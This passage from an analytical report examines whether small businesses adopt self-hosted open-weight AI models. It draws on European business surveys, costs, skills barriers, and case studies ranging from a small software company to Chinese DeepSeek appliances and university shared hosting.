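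The question covers all kinds of AI, which limits what it can show about language models. Only 38% of Spanish AI users in 2024 had technology that generates written or spoken language, and 30% had systems that recognise objects or people in images. A factory that adapts a free image-recognition program to spot faulty parts would count. An office that downloads and uses a Qwen model probably would not count unless its staff modified it. The answers also would not identify a firm that buys access to an open model from a host and uses it unmodified.

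The figures also predate DeepSeek-R1 and every other open model that leads the rankings in late 2026. Overall AI use among Spanish firms has since risen from 12.4% to 33.6%, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026). Most of today's users therefore started after the 2024 survey and may have chosen differently.

### What newer German surveys add

Newer German surveys show how firms use generative AI, which produces text or images, but they don't separate open-weight models from closed ones. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, found that the share of German establishments using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. An establishment is a single workplace, so a company with three offices counts as three. Use was most common in large and young establishments and in services that depend on specialist knowledge.

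According to the full study, IAB (2026), from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, 90% of these establishments use generally available tools. In the same survey, 16% said they buy models and have them trained further on their own data, and only 6% said they develop their own models. These last two groups make up about 4% and 1% of all German establishments.

Adapted open-weight models would probably fall into one of these two small groups, because a business usually needs access to the weights to adapt a model freely. But a supplier can adapt a closed model for a customer, so not all of the 4% use open ones. The figures also exclude establishments that use an open model without adapting it. Still, they suggest that few German workplaces have moved beyond standard tools to uses where the ability to change a model would matter.

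Engels and Scheufen found that half of the AI-using firms in their survey rely exclusively on free tools, which don't appear in payment records. Open models can't easily beat free services on price.

Confidentiality is a better reason for such firms to switch. Engels and Scheufen warn that free tools can put personal data and trade secrets at risk. A secure local model could reduce that risk, but so could a paid account with suitable contract terms. The paid account is a much smaller step for a firm that has never paid for AI.

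### Why firms say they don't use AI

Many firms without AI see no use for it, so they have not started comparing prices. IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026) reports that two-thirds of German establishments did not use AI in the second half of 2025, and that 88% of those saw no suitable use for it. About a third of non-users cited each of several other reasons, including lack of knowledge, a shortage of skilled staff, incompatible IT systems, inadequate data, and legal and data-protection concerns. The legal and data-protection concerns were most common in finance and health care.

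These answers imply a limit on how much cheaper or more private AI could raise adoption on its own. If 88% of non-users see no use for AI, at most 12% see a use but don't use it for another reason. That 12% is about 8% of all establishments. Even if open models removed every other obstacle, only these establishments would have a reason to start using AI, unless some of the others came to see a use for it.

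Some firms that don't use AI probably should. The IAB estimated how much AI could speed up the work done in each establishment. Among non-users with the most to gain, 85% saw no suitable use for it, compared with 91% of those with the least to gain. This small difference suggests that many businesses have overlooked uses that would suit them. The IAB advises trying AI on specific tasks. A free chatbot is enough for a first trial, as long as staff don't enter confidential data.

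INE found a similar pattern in Spain, where 84% of small firms in 2024 neither used AI nor had ever considered it, compared with 42% of large ones. Awareness seems to have improved since, at least in Germany, where Knauth reports that 18% of non-users in 2026 had considered AI. But about half of all German firms with at least ten staff still neither use AI nor have considered it.

INE also asked firms why they did not use AI. The percentages appear to cover only firms that had considered using it, which would explain why so few called it useless even though most German non-users saw no suitable use for it.

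| Reason for not using AI, Spain, 2024 | 10 to 49 staff | 50 to 249 staff | 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| Problems with data availability or quality | 49% | 47% | 52% |
| Costs seem too high | 47% | 46% | 46% |
| Data protection and privacy | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| Incompatible equipment, software or systems | 32% | 27% | 28% |
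| Ethical considerations | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 11% | 8% | 10% |

Cost ranks fourth among the barriers small firms report, and they cite it only slightly more often than large firms do. Firms of every size cite lack of expertise far more often. Lacking expertise is a bigger obstacle to self-hosting open models than to using hosted ones.

Small firms were about ten percentage points less likely than large ones to mention privacy, so privacy may be a stronger reason for large firms to run models locally. But the average combines sectors that differ widely. A small medical practice may worry about privacy as much as a hospital does, yet its answer would barely affect a figure that also covers builders and hotels.

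### Skills and the size gap

Other technologies show how much in-house work contributes to the gap. Statistics Finland's *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), the fuller Finnish version of its release, compares the smallest firms in the survey with the largest.

| Finnish firms, 2026 | 10 to 19 staff | 100 or more staff | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for cloud services | 78% | 96% | 1.2 |
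| Analyse data with their own staff | 33% | 78% | 2.4 |
| Have written guidelines or procedures for using AI | 16% | 68% | 4.3 |

Small firms buy services almost as often as large ones but are much less likely to do skilled work themselves. In Latvia, the gap is also smaller for bought services. Large firms there are 1.9 times as likely as small ones to pay for cloud services, but 7.4 times as likely to use business intelligence software, which analyses a company's data. If AI models follow this pattern, hosted models will spread more evenly across firm sizes than self-hosted ones.

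The lack of written guidelines should be interpreted more cautiously, because twelve people in one office can agree on rules without writing them down. But if a firm runs its own model and nobody has documented how, the system can quickly become a liability when the person who maintains it leaves.

German SMEs seem to prefer less demanding AI tools. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* that 14% use AI to generate language and 10% to recognise text, but only 3% use it for data analytics, which is more demanding.

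### Where hardware cost ranks

INE's list does not include hardware cost separately. Firms could count it under the answer that costs seem too high, and those whose computers are too old might also tick incompatible equipment. These answers rank fourth and sixth among small Spanish firms. Hardware alone cannot rank higher than the broader category of cost, so it comes behind expertise, legal doubts and data problems.

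EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports more recent results from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll. In October 2026, 50% of firms named high investment costs as a barrier, 49% named legal uncertainty and 48% named a lack of expertise. These differences are too small to rank the barriers. The survey also covers companies somewhat larger than SMEs, and its questions include automated systems for managing staff, which raise legal issues that a model for drafting letters does not.

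Investment costs can also include software, consultants and training. The price of the model is unlikely to explain why half of these firms call costs high, since an AI service can be free to try and the example firm's tokens would cost about $36 a month. Fitting AI into existing systems and teaching staff to use it probably cost more. Open weights do little to reduce either expense, and self-hosting adds to both.

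Lack of time is another obstacle, missing from both INE's list and the three main Eurobarometer barriers. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 SMEs in 12 countries and reports that time constraints, maintenance costs and skills gaps continue to hold them back. The sample is not representative, and these obstacles concern digital tools in general. Still, all three are greater for a firm that maintains its own server than for one that buys a service.

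The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium‑sized enterprises*, a discussion paper for the G7, lists four prerequisites for adoption: connectivity, skills, finance, and a combined category of data, algorithms and computing power. This is the OECD's assessment of what SMEs need, not a ranking by the firms.

Most firms that use AI have no reason to mention hardware, because the service they use runs on someone else's machines. General surveys therefore can't show how many firms would like to run a model themselves but find the equipment too expensive. To find out, researchers would have to ask firms whether they run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines, pay a host for access to one, or considered either option and decided against it. They could also ask firms that decided against it whether the reason was the machine, the staff time or the quality of the model. They could then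 compare the answers by firm size to tell whether cheaper hardware would help small firms more than large ones.

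## Reports from small organisations that run models themselves

Small organisations can run open models usefully on cheap hardware, but few of the documented cases got beyond a trial. The most detailed case comes from a software company that has its own engineers and still pays for closed models. In early 2025, many organisations in China bought machines with DeepSeek already installed, but by July sellers reported almost no repeat orders.

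In *Create Your Own Work Stack*, Bazaz, Amjad and colleagues (2026) describe how they set up a local model at their company, Grayhat Developers. Mittelstand-Digital Zentrum Chemnitz, a centre that helps small German firms with technology, reports on a furniture maker in *Unternehmenswissen mit KI schnell auffindbar machen* and on a law firm in *KI-gestützte Dokumentenanalyse in der Rechtsberatung*. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* describes a system for a hospital's newborn intensive care unit.

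| Organisation | Task | Model and machine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayhat, a software company with under 40 staff | Finding and summarising internal documents, writing work tickets | Google's Gemma on a PC with one 16 GB graphics card | In use alongside paid closed models; its own engineers maintain it |
| InVIDO, a maker of custom furniture | Answering questions from company documents | A prototype that InVIDO could host itself | No regular use reported |
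| Greinert, an employment-law firm | Analysing confidential files | Three programs for local models, which the centre tested | A written comparison |
| Newborn intensive care unit | Drafting discharge summaries | A small local computer, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the text | Text generation stayed with a closed service |

### A software company that kept its paid models

Grayhat was paying about $325 a month for seven seats on Anthropic's Claude, seven on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and some extra credits. At one point, it had used up five Claude seats halfway through the billing period. Its engineers first tried to replace the paid services entirely with open models, including Kimi and DeepSeek. On consumer hardware, the models were either too slow or too weak to change a large program without disturbing unrelated parts, so Grayhat dropped the plan.

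Grayhat then divided the work between models. Claude and Codex still do the complex programming, while the local Gemma model looks up information in the company's documents, summarises it for the coding agents and turns their output into tickets for staff. Grayhat later moved to a newer Gemma model. Bazaz and colleagues give the first Gemma model's size as 2.7B, a size Google did not release for Gemma 3. If they meant 27B, its weights would take about 16 GB at 4.8 bits and leave no memory on the card for a conversation.

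Staff at Grayhat tried the first version and then stopped using it. Each had to connect the chat program to the company's document and ticket systems, which even engineers found difficult. In 11 interviews, employees made 8 comments about set-up and 7 about connecting to other tools, compared with 5 about the quality of the model. Grayhat then replaced the chat program with one that its engineers configured centrally, and use increased, although the paper does not report the number of users. Comments about set-up fell to 3, while those about reliability rose from 2 to 7. The second set of comments came from chat messages instead of interviews, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

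The savings are small. Bazaz and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of their paid AI use went on coordination, and that the local model can take over about 90% of that, saving $88 to $117 a month. Running the local machine costs $10 to $30, which leaves $58 to $107 before the cost of the machine or the engineers' time. At $60 an hour, one or two hours of upkeep would use up the rest. Upkeep took the engineers away from paying work, because they had to solve network problems, add a backup power supply and build monitoring.

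Even the $88 to $117 is only an estimate of value. Grayhat pays a fixed price per seat, so its bill falls only if it cancels seats, and it would have to cancel about two Claude seats and two Codex seats to save $90. If it keeps them all, the benefit is that the seats take longer to reach their limits.

Fixed-price subscriptions are also hard for a local machine to beat on cost when use is heavy, so they can be good value for programmers even if they look expensive for an ordinary office. Grayhat recorded over 25.9 billion tokens. At $0.10 per million, OpenAI's discounted price for repeated text on GPT-6.1 Sol, those tokens would cost about $2,600, as much as eight months of Grayhat's subscriptions.

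Better hardware might not have changed Grayhat's decision to keep its paid coding agents. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) followed one developer at Pegatron, a large Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, who worked for 28 days with Claude Opus and then for 28 days with GLM, the strongest open model for coding at the time, running on four data-centre processors. The share of code changes that were repairs rose from 45.9% with Claude Opus to 74.9% with GLM. The developer also switched agent programs, which may explain part of the increase.

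GLM was 40.1% cheaper overall than Claude if Pegatron shared the processors among several users, and 43.8% more expensive if it reserved them for this work. As in the cost models, Peng and colleagues thus found that savings depend on utilisation. Pegatron can keep its machines busy far more easily than a firm of 40 people can.

### Organisations with confidential files

InVIDO chose to run a model itself because of privacy rather than price. Christian Brenner, who leads the IT project, said that sending the company's data to an outside cloud provider was out of the question. The prototype searches company documents for relevant passages, then writes an answer that shows its sources. Mittelstand-Digital Zentrum Chemnitz says this can shorten searches, but reports no measured time savings or costs.

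The law firm's case ended earlier, with a comparison of tools to help it choose. Greinert handles health data and other personal details about its clients' employees, and the centre ruled out Microsoft's Copilot because Copilot could not guarantee enough separation of data. The team then used realistic sample documents to test GPT4All, LM Studio and AnythingLLM, which run models on an ordinary computer. European cloud services were also acceptable, so the firm could meet its requirements with a hosted open model, without buying a machine.

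A system described as "local" can still rely on a model that runs elsewhere. In the newborn unit's system, an Nvidia device inside the hospital network collected the patient records, prepared the prompts and checked the results, but the researchers sent the prompts to OpenAI because they wanted a model that would stay the same while they developed the system. An organisation that buys "local AI" for privacy should therefore ask where the model runs.

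Clinics could gain a lot from help with paperwork. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* cites internal data from KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation provider, which suggest that therapists spend about 50% more time on client-related administration than with clients, or three hours for every two. On a day with three hours of administration, a model that cut this time by 10% would save 18 minutes, which is as much as the clinic in the earlier cost example needed to save in a month to justify its desktop. This saving is hypothetical, not a result from the pilot.

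Large hospitals have gone further, using resources that a small practice lacks. The Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels spent about $400,000 on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. The researchers measured how much staff used it but chose not to measure time savings. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports that University Hospital Bonn runs open models for more than 10,000 employees.

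In Bonn's one-week trial with radiologists, the models were fast enough for routine text work. The risk was lower when they worked from text that the doctor supplied than when they had to produce something new, such as a conclusion from a list of findings. This applies to small clinics too, so a small practice would be wise to start with tasks based on supplied text, whatever machine it uses.

### China's DeepSeek appliances

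An appliance is a computer sold with a model and the software to run it. In theory it suits an organisation with no engineers, because the seller has already done the difficult setup. According to Liang's *China's AI appliance chaos*, more than 100 DeepSeek-branded systems came onto the Chinese market after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. Machines with the full model cost up to 100 times as much as those with a distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. Two machines sold under the DeepSeek name could therefore give very different answers.

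Zhao (2025) interviewed people in the trade for *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The price of a leading maker's machine with Nvidia's H20 processors rose in two months from 1.3 million yuan (roughly $180,000) to about 1.5 million yuan (roughly $210,000). State-owned companies and financial institutions bought many of the expensive machines. From April, budgets fell to between 200,000 and 400,000 yuan ($28,000 to $56,000), usually for one or two machines with models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. These buyers were mostly universities, local companies and municipal governments in smaller cities.

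Even the cheaper machines were expensive for a small organisation. Spread over three years, $28,000 comes to about $780 a month before electricity and upkeep, compared with the $36 the example firm would pay for tokens.

Many machines seem to have stood idle. One dealer who sold 20 or 30 of them in the first half of 2025 knew of only one that the buyer actually used. Among the sellers Zhao asked, only one had a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines. Dealers do not see everything that happens after delivery, and a few months is a short time to judge a new system. But the scarcity of repeat orders also suggests low use, since an organisation using its first machine to capacity would probably want another.

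The only machine in real use belonged to a foreign-trade company with hundreds of stores, which adapted a model for customer service. Each employee could now manage four or five stores instead of one or two, and the company expected to recover its costs the following year. With 300 stores, for example, it would need about 67 people for this work instead of 200, saving about 133 salaries. A shop with two employees could buy the same machine but would save far less on salaries.

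Several things went wrong for the other buyers. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, which accompanies an English translation of Zhao's article, concludes that early buyers mainly wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek. Some investment funds spent hundreds of thousands of yuan just to try a 70B model. Even the leading hardware makers sold supporting software with only 10% to 20% of their machines, so many buyers had a working model that was not connected to their work.

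The promise of easy installation was also exaggerated. Reliability testing at the customer's site took one salesperson more than a month at first, and later one or two weeks. Smaller models could search a company's documents in a demonstration but struggled to do so reliably in daily use. Outdated computer systems caused problems in small hospitals, while large hospitals had more simultaneous users than a machine could serve. An appliance saves the buyer from having to choose hardware and install a model, but most of the work in these cases came after installation.

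### Sharing one machine among many users

Organisations can avoid idle capacity by sharing hardware, and the best evidence that this works comes from universities. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop on how Dutch institutions run open models. Nebula, a service at the university VU, needs only two graphics processors and has so far handled its load, with a peak of about 35 simultaneous users. TU Delft runs several models on one machine with three processors. Both universities have technical staff to support these services.

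A few heavy users can overload a shared machine. Blablador, a service of the German Helmholtz research centres, started on a few consumer graphics cards and later moved to larger machines. It had to limit how many requests each user could send once people began to use AI agents. The Dutch research IT organisation SURF, which is piloting a national service, had a similar experience. Small firms that shared a machine would need a similar limit so that one firm's programmers could not slow down everyone else.

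An IT service company could offer the same thing to its clients. Ten firms like the example firm would together use 100 million tokens a month, which is about the most that the $4,000 desktop can process in working hours. If upkeep still took four hours a month, each firm's share would be about $36, the same as it would pay for GPT-6.2 Sol. But ten sets of user accounts would probably take longer to manage, and the firms would have to wait for one another at busy times. They would also be sending their data to another company, which raises much the same privacy questions as using a large hosted service.

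Public bodies in Germany have started to help SMEs use open models. The research institute fortiss runs Llama and DeepSeek models on its own hardware because, it says, most SMEs lack the equipment and knowledge to do so. Bielefeld University's state-funded project *LLM4KMU* aims to improve SMEs' use of open models. Ayunis (2026) offers municipalities an open-source platform that works with open-weight or self-hosted models and lets towns share what they build. None of these descriptions names an SME or town that relies on a self-hosted model.

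There is equally little evidence on the EU's AI Factories, which give companies, including SMEs, access to public supercomputers. The Dutch workshop discussed them only as a possible future source of more powerful machines, and Ahmed and colleagues say it is still unclear how they relate to existing services. A supercomputer is better suited to a short project, such as adapting a model, than to answering staff questions all day. Blablador may be closer to what a small firm needs, since it already offers industry users separate access with its own selection of models.

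### Who is drawn to open models

Iz Beltagy, who directs AI research at the Allen Institute for AI, told IT Brew that interest in open models is greatest among businesses in regulated fields such as finance and health care, and among those with enough traffic for costs to matter. The institute develops open models, so Beltagy has a stake in their success, but the cases fit the description fairly well. InVIDO, Greinert and the hospitals wanted to protect data, while Grayhat and the Chinese trading company had a lot of repetitive work.

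An organisation can use models heavily without having many staff. *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes using two mini PCs to process millions of tokens a day and save on fees. The 40-person example firm uses at most a sixth as many tokens.

However, strict confidentiality rules don't always lead an organisation to host its own model. In *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026), lawyers at small Canadian firms say that ChatGPT and Claude are useful and fairly cheap, but that they don't know whether they may upload client documents. Clear guidance from their regulator might help them more than a graphics card for running their own model. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) argues that public defenders' offices in the US could use open models, since their tasks don't need the most advanced ones. It adds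 that the offices would need their own technical expertise, which small law firms tend to lack.

Larger companies are still mostly experimenting with open models. Scott Likens, PwC's global chief AI engineer, told IT Brew that clients often ask about open models but that Likens does not yet see them in use at scale. Rajeev Singh, who runs the software company Smartsheet, said the company prefers the best closed models for now because speed to market matters more than cost. It is unsurprising that few small firms have adopted open models when companies with engineering departments are still waiting.

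### How success stories are selected

Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, describes a financial technology company that cut its token costs by 30% within two weeks of moving most of its engineering work to open models. The company is an unnamed client of Ollama, which Morgan runs, and suppliers choose which customers to write about. Before the change, engineers who chose the most expensive closed models by default accounted for 85% of the company's spending. Cheaper closed models might have saved as much, but Morgan does not make that comparison.

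Research papers have a milder version of the same problem. Bazaz and colleagues evaluate a system they built and plan to package for others to install. Their account is more credible because they report the failed first version and say that the savings may not carry over to other organisations. Outside experts did the technical work in the Chemnitz projects, so they provide little evidence of what the two firms could have done alone.

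Firms are also less likely to publish their failures. A firm that tries a local model for a fortnight and goes back to ChatGPT has no reason to write a paper about it. Suppose 1,000 small firms try self-hosting and 50 succeed. If 10 of the successful firms and 5 of the others publish an account, two-thirds of the published cases are successes, although only 5% of the firms succeeded. The true numbers are unknown. Mäkelä (2025), in *Adapting organizational IT-solutions for local large language model support*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to the practical side of local deployment.
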